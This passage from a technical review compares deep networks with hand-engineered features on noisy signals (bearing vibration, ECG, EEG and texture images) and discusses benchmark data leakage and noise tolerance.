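Each time a rolling element strikes a pit in the outer race, the metal rings briefly at a frequency much higher than the strike rate of 108 Hz, often several kilohertz. Most of the fault's power is near that ringing frequency, so the ordinary spectrum may show little at 108 Hz. Envelope analysis recovers the strike rate by keeping only a band around the ringing frequency, tracing the outline (envelope) of the oscillation, and taking the Fourier transform of that outline. A peak at 108 Hz, with others at its multiples, indicates a pit in the outer race. One second of signal contains 108 strikes, and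 the transform adds them up while random noise partly cancels.

Kurtosis is a simpler measure of how spiky a signal is. For a signal x with mean zero,

kurtosis = mean(x⁴) / [mean(x²)]²

Gaussian noise has a kurtosis of 3. Sharp bursts in a faulty bearing's signal raise its kurtosis, and adding Gaussian noise brings it back toward 3. If the kurtosis is 15 without added noise, it falls to 6 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB and to 3.1 at −10 dB, which is hard to distinguish from noise alone.

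Spiky noise causes the opposite error, because stray impulses raise the kurtosis of even a healthy bearing's signal. *Bearing damage detection with orthogonal and non-negative low-rank feature extraction* (2024) simulates a fault with 30 impulses a second, ringing at 2.5 kHz, and adds stray impulses up to five times as large, ringing at 6 kHz. Envelope analysis can exclude stray impulses if they ring in a different band from the fault or come at irregular times.

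### Wide filters on raw vibration

In *A New Deep Learning Model for Fault Diagnosis*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2017) replaced these formulas with a convolutional network that reads raw vibration. They used the most popular dataset in this field, recordings from a motor test rig at Case Western Reserve University. The network had to distinguish ten conditions: a healthy bearing, and three sizes of fault in each of the inner race, the outer race and a ball. Each window held 2,048 samples, or about five turns of the shaft.

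The first layer has 16 filters, each 64 samples long, while the filters in the four later convolutional layers are three samples long. Averaging over 64 samples can improve the SNR by up to 18 dB, compared with 4.8 dB for three. A longer filter can also separate closer frequencies. At 12,000 samples a second, the limit is about 190 Hz apart for 64 samples and about 4,000 Hz for three. After training, most of the first-layer filters responded to one or two frequency bands in the low and middle range, so they suppressed high-frequency noise. The network then discards negative values and keeps the larger of each neighbouring pair, which roughly traces the envelope of the filtered signal.

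Zhang and colleagues trained the network on the original recordings and added white Gaussian noise only to the test windows. The entries are accuracies.

| First-layer filters | −4 dB | −2 dB | 0 dB | 2 dB | 4 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 samples | 27.1% | 40.9% | 55.4% | 72.0% | 85.7% | 99.4% |
| 64 samples | 51.8% | 67.2% | 82.0% | 93.1% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| 112 samples | 67.0% | 80.8% | 90.5% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
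| 64 samples, adapted to the test data | 92.6% | 96.8% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

Lengthening the filters from 16 to 64 samples let the network tolerate about 3.5 dB more noise at 82% accuracy. But the comparison with a shallow model gives little evidence that deep networks tolerate noise better. Zhang and colleagues describe their network's noise tolerance as almost the same as that of a support vector machine using Fourier spectra, whose results they plot without listing the figures. They presumably mean the network without adaptation, since they report that the adapted version beat every other method. Given the same spectra, a network with three hidden layers did much worse than both the support vector machine and Zhang's unadapted network, so depth alone didn't provide noise tolerance.

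The adaptation step changes how the network standardises its internal values. Each layer computes

output = γ · (x − mean) / √variance + β

where training sets γ and β. Normally the mean and variance also come from the training data. Noise shifts both, so Zhang and colleagues recalculated them from the noisy test windows. This was worth about 6 dB at 93% accuracy.

The step used the whole test set, though not its labels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a system in use would have only part of this information. The test set also contained the ten conditions in equal numbers, like the training set. A real machine may run for months with a healthy bearing, and its average vibration would then differ from the training average even without extra noise. The support vector machine had no comparable step.

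The network had a clearer advantage when the load on the motor changed. Trained at one load and tested at another, it averaged 90.0% without adaptation and 95.9% with it. The support vector machine scored below 70%.

Training on noisy data makes a large difference here, as it does in speech recognition. *Bearing Fault Diagnosis Using Lightweight and Robust One-Dimensional Convolution Neural Network* (2022) reports over 97% accuracy at −10 dB for a network trained with added white noise. Because the training and test noise matched, this result doesn't show that the design is better than Zhang and colleagues'.

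### One bearing in both sets

The Case Western Reserve dataset has a serious limitation for all these tests. Its makers cut the faults by electrical discharge and damaged only one bearing for each combination of fault type, size and end of the motor. A network with a class for each type and size can therefore score perfectly by recognising individual bearings. Changing the load doesn't prevent this, because the same bearings ran at every load. Motion-sensor data has a similar problem when a random split puts the same person in both the training and test sets.

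Hendriks, Dumond and Knox (2022), in *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset*, proposed holding out a fault size for testing, which also holds out the damaged bearings of that size. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in this study and three others with stricter splits, accuracy fell from near 100% to between about 40% and 60%. But the dataset has only one healthy pair of bearings, and Hendriks and colleagues put signals from that pair in both the training and test sets. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) points out that any split of the healthy pair's signals leaks information, so the results of Hendriks and colleagues may still be too high.

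Random splits also give over-optimistic results for models with hand-engineered features. Abburi, Chaudhary and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches* (2023), found this for random forests, support vector machines and other classifiers. In *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, a McMaster University thesis, methods based on frequency and envelope analysis lost more than 40% of their accuracy depending on how the data were split.

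These drops could also have come from training on fewer bearings, since some were held out. Vieira and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by training a network once and changing only the test set. Their network used Zhang and colleagues' design, which has a separate yes-or-no output for each fault type.

The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random window with the fault than to a random window without it. Random guessing gives 50%. The table shows the average AUROC over fault types for networks that read raw vibration. The other two datasets come from Paderborn University and the University of Ottawa.

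| Source of the test windows | Case Western Reserve | Paderborn | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings absent from training | 63.2% | 54.3% | 87.3% |
| Training bearings under another load, setting or fault severity | 100.0% | 86.9% | 90.2% |
| Later parts of the training recordings | 100.0% | 98.6% | 99.9% |

The Ottawa figure in the middle row understates the effect, because only some of the test windows came from training bearings. On the Case Western Reserve data, a network trained on one recording of each fault type made no errors on the same bearings at other loads, but did little better than guessing on new bearings.

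Flexible models can gain more from this leakage, as Vieira and colleagues show with simulated data from 48 bearings. Three features gave weak evidence of a fault, and each bearing had another feature that strongly identified it. No rule using only those three features could exceed 90.3% accuracy, but logistic regression did so when tested on the bearings it was trained on. A small decision tree, which could memorise fewer bearings, scored lower than logistic regression on that test, but higher on new bearings once the training set had at least four bearings.

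Leakage between training and test data is still widespread. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers published in 2025. Eight used random splits, nine used splits by a condition such as load, and one didn't explain how the data was split. All 18 reported results above 94%.

### Deep and feature-based models on new bearings

Vieira and colleagues also made the strongest recent comparison of the two approaches. They held out whole bearings in four datasets and averaged results over 100 splits for each. The shallow models received kurtosis, four other measures of the signal's size and shape, and the strength of the envelope spectrum at the fault frequencies and their multiples. The network received raw vibration, its spectrum or its envelope spectrum. The entries are AUROC values. The fourth dataset is from Hanoi University of Science and Technology.

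| Dataset | Network, raw signal | Network, spectrum | Network, envelope spectrum | Random forest on features | Support vector machine on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western Reserve | 63.2% | 70.9% | 74.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Hanoi | 76.9% | 69.4% | 74.3% | 80.5% | 74.6% |
| Paderborn | 55.1% | 63.9% | 79.6% | 69.8% | 64.4% |
| Ottawa | 90.7% | 93.1% | 89.9% | 85.6% | 81.3% |

With raw signals, the network beat the random forest only on the Ottawa data. On Paderborn, replacing the raw signal with its envelope spectrum raised the network's score by 24.5 points and put it ahead of the forest, but the ranking is uncertain because the standard deviation across splits was 13 to 20 points. A deep network using an expert's representation was also the most reliable system for unfamiliar radio signals.

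Vieira and colleagues attribute the network's success on Ottawa to the variety of that dataset, which records every bearing when healthy and at two stages of damage. Training on more bearings improved results in all four datasets, and on Ottawa it did so even when the total number of training windows stayed the same. The random forest's features also depend on the shaft speed and the bearing's dimensions, information that the network lacked.

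Even the best systems would give many false alarms. If the Ottawa network is set to catch 90% of faults, it falsely detects inner-race, outer-race and ball faults in 7% to 9% of the windows without them, and cage faults in 46%. At the same detection rate, the random forest on the Case Western Reserve data has false alarm rates of 27% to 42%.

Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik, in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis* (2026), obtained results more favourable to deep models. They kept whole recordings together and tested six kinds of change. The entries are F1 scores for the best model of each type.

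| Change between training and test | Features, shallow model | Deep model |
|---|---|---|
| Load, Case Western Reserve | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Sampling rate and setup, Case Western Reserve | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| Fault size, Case Western Reserve | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Operating condition, Paderborn | 49.1% | 53.7% |
| Artificial to natural damage, Paderborn | 63.4% | 63.7% |
| Individual bearings, Paderborn | 35.5% | 32.6% |

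Knap and colleagues used general measures of the signal's size, spikiness and spectrum, while Vieira and colleagues added the envelope spectrum at the fault frequencies. This probably explains much of the difference between their results. The shallow model's small advantage on new Paderborn bearings means little, because the test set contained only four bearings.

*Domain shifts in industrial condition monitoring* (Goodarzi, Schütze and Schneider, 2025) compared deep classifiers with feature-based methods on seven classification tasks using industrial sensor data. With random splits, all models were nearly perfect on five tasks. When the researchers held out a whole load, setting or device, feature-based methods did better on four of the seven. Even then, the training and test data in the two bearing tasks shared bearings. On recordings from an electromechanical axis, where whole devices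 were held out, every method did little better than guessing.

### Computer-generated noise and factory noise

Experiments with new bearings test distribution shift, while most experiments on noise add white noise by computer. *FaultNet* (2020), for example, did this at seven noise levels and found that a random forest was the most robust of its shallow models. *A Graph Reconstruction by Dynamic Signal Coefficient for Fault Classification* (2023) gives the usual justification, which is that factory noise is the sum of many independent sources and so tends towards a Gaussian distribution. The argument fails if one source, such as a nearby press, dominates. Even if the noise is Gaussian, it isn't necessarily white, because motors and pumps concentrate their noise at particular frequencies, which may overlap with the ringing of a damaged bearing.

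*Classifier-guided neural blind deconvolution* (2024) added recorded airplane and truck noise to Paderborn vibration signals. The networks performed worse with this noise than with Gaussian noise, but better than with Laplace noise, which has more extreme values. The paper concludes that synthetic noise is a good substitute for recorded noise. But the synthetic noise was added at a signal-to-noise ratio of −4 dB, while the recorded noise was scaled to match the power of the vibration, apparently giving a ratio of 0 dB. If so, the networks performed worse with recorded noise than with Gaussian noise of 2.5 times its power, and tests with Gaussian noise may make classifiers look more robust than they are.

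In one experiment, *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) adds constant noise to the healthy part of a recording and steadily growing noise to the faulty part, to imitate wear. A detector can then find the fault by measuring the noise, so the experiment doesn't test tolerance to sensor noise. The paper does warn that its synthetic tests measure sensitivity to specific corruptions rather than performance in the field.

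*Toward Multimodal Industrial Fault Analysis* (2026) offers a more realistic test, though for chain conveyors rather than bearings. The researchers played recorded factory noise through two loudspeakers while microphones and vibration sensors monitored the conveyor. They recorded both healthy and faulty operation with and without the noise, so the presence of noise doesn't reveal whether the conveyor is faulty. But loudspeakers can't fully reproduce the vibration that neighbouring machines send through a factory floor.

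## Heart and brain recordings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the voltage that the heart produces on the skin, which is about a millivolt during a heartbeat. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the voltage that the brain produces on the scalp, which is usually only tens of microvolts. Other sources of voltage near the electrodes are often stronger. A blink can produce a slow swing of 100 microvolts or more at the forehead, muscles produce activity from about 20 Hz to several hundred Hz, and a loose electrode or a moving cable causes drifts and sudden jumps.

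Filters can't remove all of this noise because it overlaps the signal in frequency. The sharp spike of a heartbeat contains frequencies above 20 Hz, where muscle noise is strong, and movement produces the same low frequencies as slow brain rhythms. Each recording already contains the noise, so researchers rarely know its signal-to-noise ratio. Labels are scarce too, because each one takes a specialist's time.

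### A contest with a class for noise

Entrants in the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2017 wrote programs to detect atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Clifford, Liu and colleagues, who organised the contest, describe it in *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* (2017). The contest used 12,186 recordings from people who had bought a handheld device made by AliveCor. The user holds one electrode in each hand for about 30 seconds, and the device sends the signal as sound to a phone's microphone. Many recordings were upside down because users could hold the device either way round.

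The organisers released 8,528 recordings for training and kept 3,658 for a hidden test. Each recording belonged to one of four classes: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, another abnormal rhythm, or too noisy to classify.

In a normal heartbeat, a small bump called the P wave comes before the spike. In atrial fibrillation, the P wave is missing and the spikes come at irregular intervals. Noise can imitate both signs by hiding the P wave and adding false spikes. Suppose a heart beats exactly once a second for 30 seconds, and one false spike splits an interval into 0.4 and 0.6 seconds. The standard deviation of the intervals, divided by their mean, rises from 0 to 13%, but the median interval is still one second. An expert can therefore make rhythm features more tolerant of noise by using medians.

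The final score was the average of the F1 scores for the three rhythm classes, leaving out the noisy class. A program that labelled a noisy recording as atrial fibrillation still lost points, because the false detection lowered its precision for atrial fibrillation.

Even experts found it hard to decide which recordings were too noisy. The original labels classed 46 training recordings as too noisy, and the organisers raised this to 284 after checking the recordings by eye. They later asked eight experts to relabel the 1,129 test recordings on which the leading programs disagreed most. The experts' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.245, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For recordings previously labelled "other", meaning another abnormal rhythm, they voted "normal" more than twice as often as "other". The relabelling raised the noisy share of the test set from 3.6% to 6.9%, while the training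 share stayed at 3.3%, so the two sets of labels followed different standards.

### Four tied winners

Four of the 75 teams tied for first place with a rounded score of 0.83. Three of them gave their classifiers only hand-engineered features, and the fourth built a hybrid.

Zabihi, Bahrami Rad and colleagues (2017), in *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in ECG Hand-held Devices*, had the simplest design of the four. They computed 491 features and gave the 150 most useful to a random forest, which scored 0.826. Datta, Puri and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Normal, AF and other Abnormal ECG Rhythms*, first separated normal and other rhythms from atrial fibrillation and noise, then separated the two classes within each pair. According to *Enhancing ECG Analysis of Implantable Cardiac Monitor Data* (2023), they used 150 features and AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers. Their system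 scored 0.829.

Teijeiro, García and colleagues (2017) got the highest score, 0.831, in *Arrhythmia Classification from the Abductive Interpretation of Short Single-Lead ECG Records*. Their software starts with a standard detector's list of heartbeats and looks for the sequence of known rhythms that best explains it. It discards beats that no rhythm can explain and looks for beats that a rhythm predicts but the detector missed. In one noisy recording, this removed many false beats and left a single normal rhythm.

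Teijeiro and colleagues then trained two classifiers on the results. An ensemble of decision trees received 79 features summarising the whole recording, while a recurrent network received features of each beat in order. Both averaged 0.83 on held-out training data, so the deep model did no better than the trees on its own. The two made somewhat different errors, however, and combining them raised the score to 0.85.

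*ENCASE* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) fed expert features and features from two deep networks into an ensemble of decision trees. The system scored 0.825. Adding the learned features raised the average for the three rhythm classes from 0.82 to 0.87 on held-out training data, but only from 0.83 to 0.84 on the hidden recordings available during the contest.

Deep models without expert features scored almost as well. In the ranking on PhysioNet's *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* page, a convolutional recurrent network by Zihlmann and colleagues tied for fifth with an ensemble of decision trees by Bin and colleagues, both scoring 0.821. The hidden test had only 286 recordings of atrial fibrillation, so such small differences in score can't establish which approach is better.

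Clifford and colleagues suggest that 8,528 training recordings may have been too few to give complex models an advantage. Combining programs improved results more than choosing between them. A vote among all 75 programs scored 0.855, and a weighted vote among 45 scored 0.858. Adding measures of signal quality to the weighted vote raised its score to 0.868. Seltzer and colleagues' speech network also improved when it received an estimate of the noise.

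### Scores on the noisy recordings

In *Comparing Feature-Based Classifiers and Convolutional Neural Networks to Detect Arrhythmia*, Andreotti, Carr and colleagues (2017) compared two systems. One computed 169 features and combined decision trees with a small neural network. The other was a deep convolutional network that took the raw signal as input. They also trained the deep network on a larger set that added 2,000 segments of atrial fibrillation, 2,000 simulated noisy recordings and time-reversed copies of the real noisy ones.

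The table shows F1 scores on the noisy class. The middle column comes from cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a different part of the training set for testing.

| System | Cross-validation | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Zabihi and colleagues, features | 61.1% | 50.4% |
| Hong and colleagues, expert features | 65.7% | – |
| Hong and colleagues, hybrid | 81.6% | 56.7% |
| Andreotti and colleagues, features of whole recording | 50.5% | – |
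| Andreotti and colleagues, features of 10-second segments | 66.0% | – |
| Andreotti and colleagues, deep network | 60.2% | – |
| Andreotti and colleagues, deep network with added data | 65.6% | – |

The hybrid's 81.6% is unreliable because Hong and colleagues used the early labels, which marked only 46 recordings as noisy. On the hidden test, the hybrid scored 6 points higher than the random forest on noisy recordings but 2 points lower on atrial fibrillation. In Andreotti and colleagues' results, neither approach has a clear advantage. Dividing the recording into segments raised the feature-based score by more than the difference between the feature-based and network scores.

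The added data raised the network's average score over all four classes from 62.4% to 72.1% but did not improve the feature-based system. On the part of the hidden test available during the contest, the network then scored 83% and the feature-based system 79%. Andreotti and colleagues entered the network, which scored 79% on the full test and finished 25th.

They also trained a network without any noisy recordings, and it scored 52% on the partial test. The lack of noisy examples may explain part of the drop in score, but not all of it. About 4% of the test recordings were noisy. If the network had labelled all of them as normal, its score on the normal class would have fallen by about 3 points, but it fell by 22. This network also read 30 seconds of signal instead of 60, and some other fault may have contributed.

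The contest's results were typical of the period. A review of 191 papers, *Opportunities and Challenges of Deep Learning Methods for Electrocardiogram Data* (2020), concluded that deep models had become about as accurate as feature-based methods, and that a deep ensemble using expert features gave the best results.

### Detecting abnormal EEGs

Gemein, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Machine-Learning-Based Diagnostics of EEG Pathology*, made a similar comparison with EEGs. They used 2,993 hospital recordings of at least 15 minutes each from 2,329 patients. Doctors had labelled each recording normal or abnormal, and the abnormal ones came from people with conditions such as epilepsy, stroke and Alzheimer's disease. The 276 test recordings all came from patients who were not in the training set.

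Both kinds of model received the same cleaned signals from 21 electrodes. Gemein and colleagues discarded the first minute of each recording because it contained many artefacts, perhaps from technicians adjusting the cap or patients getting comfortable. They also limited voltages to 800 microvolts in either direction, since the brain can't produce larger ones at the scalp.

For the feature-based models, 8,631 features were computed from every six seconds of signal, and the median of each was taken over the recording. A random forest with these features was 84.1% accurate, and software that chose and tuned its own classifiers reached 84.7%. A support vector machine did better, at 85.9%, with only 231 numbers that describe how the electrodes' signals vary together. Four deep networks scored between 83.4% and 86.2%.

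The best network beat the best feature-based model by 0.3 points, equivalent to less than one test recording. No difference between any two models was statistically significant. The models also seemed to use similar evidence, mainly slow activity below 8 Hz near the temples.

Gemein and colleagues conclude that deep learning had looked better than it was in earlier papers because those papers lacked a good feature-based comparison. The only published feature-based result on this dataset had been 78.8%, from a system that used a single type of feature borrowed from speech recognition, and networks had easily beaten it. O'Shea and colleagues' radio network likewise lost about half of its advantage when they compared it with better expert features.

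### How disagreement between raters limits accuracy

Gemein and colleagues suspect that about 86% is close to the highest accuracy anyone could measure. In two older studies, pairs of neurologists agreed on whether an EEG was normal in 86% of cases in one and 88% in the other. If experts disagree that often, some of the labels must be wrong, and a classifier that gets one of those recordings right is marked wrong.

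The size of this effect depends on how raters make mistakes. Suppose each rater mislabels a share *e* of recordings, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 87% gives an *e* of about 7%, so a perfect classifier would score 93% against one rater's labels. For a classifier with true accuracy A, whose errors are unrelated to the rater's,

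measured accuracy = 0.93 × A + 0.07 × (1 − A)

A measured accuracy of 86% then corresponds to a true accuracy of about 92%, almost as good as the rater's. By the same formula, a classifier that is truly 5 points more accurate than another will score 4.3 points higher. Label errors therefore limit how much higher deep models can score, but they wouldn't hide a large difference in accuracy.

This estimate is rough because real raters tend to disagree about the same difficult recordings. Other evidence suggests that the limit is above 86%. Two groups that trained on extra data, apparently including 10,000 more normal recordings, reported 87.3% and 89.1% on the same dataset. The hospital that published the dataset reports 97% to 100% agreement between its raters, although Gemein and colleagues note that the students who reviewed the labels already knew the diagnoses.

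### Classifying by covariance

The 231 numbers that did so well come from a method developed for brain–computer interfaces, which let people control a device through their EEG. In one common design, the user imagines moving a hand or both feet. Imagining a right-hand movement weakens rhythms between about 8 and 30 Hz over the left side of the brain, so the distribution of power over the electrodes helps show which movement the user imagined.

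The method first filters the signals to that range of frequencies. For each trial, a few seconds in which the user imagines one movement, it then computes a covariance matrix. This is a table with one entry for every pair of electrodes:

C(i, j) = mean over time of xᵢ · xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the filtered signals at electrodes i and j. Entries with i = j give the power at one electrode, and the others show how strongly two electrodes rise and fall together. Next, the method measures how far apart two matrices P₁ and P₂ are:

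distance = √(Σₖ [ln λₖ]²)

The numbers λₖ are the eigenvalues of P₁⁻¹P₂. Each is the ratio of the two trials' power for one weighted combination of electrodes.

The simplest classifier averages the training matrices of each class and assigns a new trial to the class with the nearest average. A more accurate version converts each matrix into a list of numbers, called its position in the tangent space, and gives the list to a shallow model such as logistic regression. The conversion roughly preserves the distances between matrices.

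The covariance method suits small, noisy datasets because it leaves the classifier little to learn. Four seconds of signal from 22 electrodes, at 250 readings a second, contain 22,000 values, but the covariance matrix has only 253 distinct entries. Each entry is an average over 1,000 readings, which cancels part of the random noise. A network, by contrast, has to learn from a few dozen trials that power and covariance are the useful quantities.

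Some disturbances also don't change the distance at all. If the power at one electrode is 4 units in one trial and 8 in another, the distance is ln 2, or 0.69. Doubling the amplifier's gain raises the powers to 16 and 32, but the distance is still 0.69. The same holds for any fixed, reversible mixing of the electrodes' signals, which matters because the skull blurs together the activity of different brain areas. But the disturbance must affect both trials equally, so the distance doesn't automatically correct for a cap that moves between training and use.

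However, if muscle activity adds 10 units of power to both trials, their powers rise from 4 and 8 to 14 and 18, and the distance between them shrinks from 0.69 to 0.25. Covariance features therefore tolerate changes in gain and mixing much better than added noise.

### Covariance against deep networks

*The largest EEG-based BCI reproducibility study for open science* (Chevallier, Carrara and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 methods on 36 public datasets. It used deep networks for imagined movements, the subject of 14 of those datasets. The table shows average results for several methods. The first two columns give AUROC, where guessing scores 50%, and the third gives accuracy on tasks with three to seven classes.

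| Method | Left or right hand | Right hand or feet | Three to seven classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance, tangent space | 82.1% | 88.1% | 72.7% |
| Covariance, nearest average | 68.6% | 77.7% | 54.5% |
| Spatial filters, support vector machine | 77.7% | 84.6% | 63.6% |
| ShallowConvNet, best network | 78.0% | 83.6% | 63.9% |
| EEGNet | 72.1% | 80.5% | 54.9% |
| EEGTCNet | 64.8% | 71.2% | 38.0% |

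The tangent-space method did best in all three tests. Covariance features with the nearest-average rule did worse than ShallowConvNet and, in all three tests, slightly worse than EEGNet, so the features alone were not enough to beat the networks. The spatial filters, an older hand-engineered method that finds combinations of electrodes whose power differs most between classes, roughly matched the best network.

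ShallowConvNet's design itself draws heavily on expert knowledge. Its designers modelled it on a feature-based method, with steps that square the signal and take a logarithm, so that it computes the power in a frequency band. Snoap's radio networks also improved when they contained layers that squared the signal.

Chevallier and colleagues attribute the networks' poor results partly to a lack of training data and report that networks usually need more than 150 trials per class. Their results for individual datasets partly support this. The table lists accuracies on the tasks with three to seven classes.

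| Dataset | Trials per class in a session | Covariance, tangent space | ShallowConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexMI | 20 | 69.8% | 50.0% |
| PhysionetMI | 23 | 59.9% | 41.9% |
| Zhou2016 | 50 | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| BNCI2014-001 | 72 | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Weibo2014 | 79 | 63.8% | 48.9% |
| Schirrmeister2017 | 241 | 85.5% | 85.1% |

With about 20 trials per class, the covariance method scored 18 to 20 points higher. With 50 or more, the two methods scored about the same on three of the four datasets. The exception, Weibo2014, has the most classes, seven, and telling them apart may take more trials.

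The comparison was somewhat unfair to the networks. Chevallier and colleagues tuned many of the other methods' settings for each dataset, but they used the networks' published settings and didn't add artificially altered training examples, which can help considerably. But tuning may not explain the whole gap. A tangent-space method with plain logistic regression, for which they list no tuned settings, scored 81.5% on left and right hands, 3.5 points more than the best network.

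They also shuffled the trials within each session before splitting them, so the training and test data came from the same person wearing the same cap on the same day. Their results are therefore good evidence about learning from few noisy trials, but don't show how well either approach works on a new person or after the cap is repositioned.

### Large pretrained models

Researchers have also pretrained large networks on unlabelled heart and brain recordings. *EEG-Bench* (Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with older methods on 11 diagnostic tasks, including detecting epilepsy, schizophrenia and Parkinson's disease, using 14 datasets. The pretrained models did well in some settings, but simpler models often remained competitive, particularly under clinical distribution shifts. This is disappointing because varied pretraining data should help most under such shifts.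 Pretrained motion-sensor networks have had similarly mixed results when tested on new people.

Covariance features are still a standard point of comparison. *NeuralBench* (2026), which covers six pretrained EEG models and eight smaller networks, uses them with logistic or ridge regression as its hand-engineered baseline.

Pretrained ECG models can fail badly when the recording device changes. A hospital ECG normally uses 12 leads, each showing the heart's activity from a different direction, while a handheld device like AliveCor's records only lead I, the voltage between the two arms. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) tests eight pretrained models with lead I alone. On the full set of labels in PTB-XL, a public ECG dataset, RELAY had the highest AUROC at 76.3%, followed by ECG-JEPA at 72.8% and ECGFounder at 66.1%. The other five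 scored between 50.9% and 54.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

No model can recover all the information in the missing leads from lead I, but RELAY's score shows that lead I contains much more than those five models used. Results also varied between datasets. On the CODE 15% benchmark, RELAY, ECGFounder and ECG-JEPA all scored between 94% and 96%, while the other five ranged from 51.7% to 71.4%. All eight are pretrained networks, so these scores can't show whether a simple classifier using heartbeat intervals and wave shapes would have done better.

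*BenchECG and xECG* (2025) also compares pretrained heart models with one another on a range of public datasets and tasks. The paper's own recurrent network, xECG, had the best overall score among the publicly available models tested.

*TolerantECG* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) also included noise and missing leads in pretraining, together with text descriptions of the heart's condition. The model ranked first or second under every signal condition tested on PTB-XL, and first on MIT-BIH, a standard collection of abnormal heart rhythms. This is multi-condition training on a larger scale, and it doesn't imply resistance to unfamiliar noise or deliberate attacks.

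## Camera images with noise, blur and bad weather

Too little training data may have limited how well deep networks did on EEGs, but labelled photographs are plentiful. ImageNet, which most image researchers of the 2010s used to train their networks, has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A network can learn features from ImageNet and apply them to quite different images, and this can help even when a task has few examples of its own.

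### Raw food under 46 lights

Cusano, Napoletano and Schettini (2015), in *Evaluating color texture descriptors under large variations of controlled lighting conditions*, compared such features with hand-engineered ones. They photographed 68 raw foods, such as salt, mango and chickpeas, under 46 kinds of lighting. The camera and the food stayed still while the brightness, direction or colour of the light changed. Software cut each photograph into 16 squares, using half for training and half for testing. It gave each test square the label of the training square with the most similar features. The software used this simple rule for every set of features, so differences in accuracy come from the features.

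The simplest hand-engineered feature was a colour histogram, which counts how often each colour value occurs. Local binary patterns describe fine texture. This method compares each pixel with its neighbours, writes 1 for each neighbour that is at least as bright and 0 for each darker one, and counts how often each pattern occurs. A third method measures the directions of edges in small patches, matches each patch to the most similar of 1,024 typical patches, called visual words, and counts the matches to each word.

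The learned features came from AlexNet, VGG-16 and several other convolutional networks, all trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, with no further training on food. The entries are average accuracies.

| Features | Same light | Brightness changed | Direction changed | LED colour changed | Colour and direction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour histogram | 97.2% | 67.1% | 64.1% | 17.4% | 12.6% |
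| Local binary patterns, grey image | 80.4% | 51.2% | 47.1% | 70.8% | 18.7% |
| Visual words, grey image | 89.7% | 87.4% | 67.4% | 88.9% | 39.3% |
| AlexNet | 94.9% | 85.0% | 80.3% | 88.6% | 39.4% |
| VGG-16 | 98.2% | 94.1% | 91.2% | 93.7% | 63.6% |

VGG-16 had the highest accuracy in every column. AlexNet, an older and smaller network, did slightly worse than visual words when only the brightness or the LED colour changed, so the result again depends on which deep network is tested.

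Visual words had one advantage over VGG-16, which is that they ignore colour. Changing the LED colour lowered their score by less than 1 point on average, compared with 4.5 points for VGG-16. For the most difficult pair of LED colours, visual words scored 86.8% and VGG-16 scored 77.6%. Cusano and colleagues also conclude that networks were less effective than such features when both the colour and direction of the light changed greatly, but their figures support this only for the weaker networks. The best hand-engineered method in that test, a more detailed version of visual words, averaged 46.0%, well below VGG-16.

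Local binary patterns do surprisingly poorly under changed brightness, given that doubling the brightness of two pixels doesn't change which is brighter. Noise probably explains part of this, because these comparisons can be very sensitive to it. A camera pixel that collects N photons on average varies randomly by about √N. With a quarter of the light, the difference between two pixels falls to a quarter but the random variation only halves, so the signal-to-noise ratio drops by 6 dB. Suppose one pixel is 3 brightness levels above its neighbour, on a scale of 256, and each has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 levels. The comparison then comes out the wrong way about a third of the time.

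Correcting the colours beforehand rarely helped the hand-engineered features but often helped VGG-16. One version of Retinex, a formula that compares each area with its surroundings, raised the network's accuracy from 63.6% to 69.0% when the light's colour and direction changed. Grey-world, a formula that rescales the colours so that the average of each photograph is grey, raised accuracy from 94.1% to 98.4% when the brightness changed but lowered it from 93.7% to 78.2% when the LED colour changed. Warm LED light contains little blue, so grey-world may have amplified the noise in the blue channel.

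### Which changes favour which features

Later comparisons covered many more textures. *Hand-crafted vs learned descriptors for color texture classification* (Napoletano, 2017) used five collections and found that learned features did significantly better on average. Hand-engineered features did better only on Outex 14, where the lighting differed between the training and test images.

In *Comparative Evaluation of Hand-Crafted Image Descriptors vs. Off-the-Shelf CNN-Based Features*, Bello-Cerezo, Bianconi and colleagues (2019) tested 35 hand-engineered and 33 learned sets of features on 23 image collections, grouped by what varied between photographs of the same material. The table compares ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, with the best hand-engineered method in each condition for textures that look the same all over, such as sand or cloth.

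| What varied | Best hand-engineered method | Its accuracy | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Colour binary patterns | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Lighting | Visual words | 87.1% | 94.8% |
| Rotation | Colour binary patterns | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Scale | Colour histogram | 81.1% | 84.5% |
| Several of these at once | Colour binary patterns | 67.9% | 83.3% |

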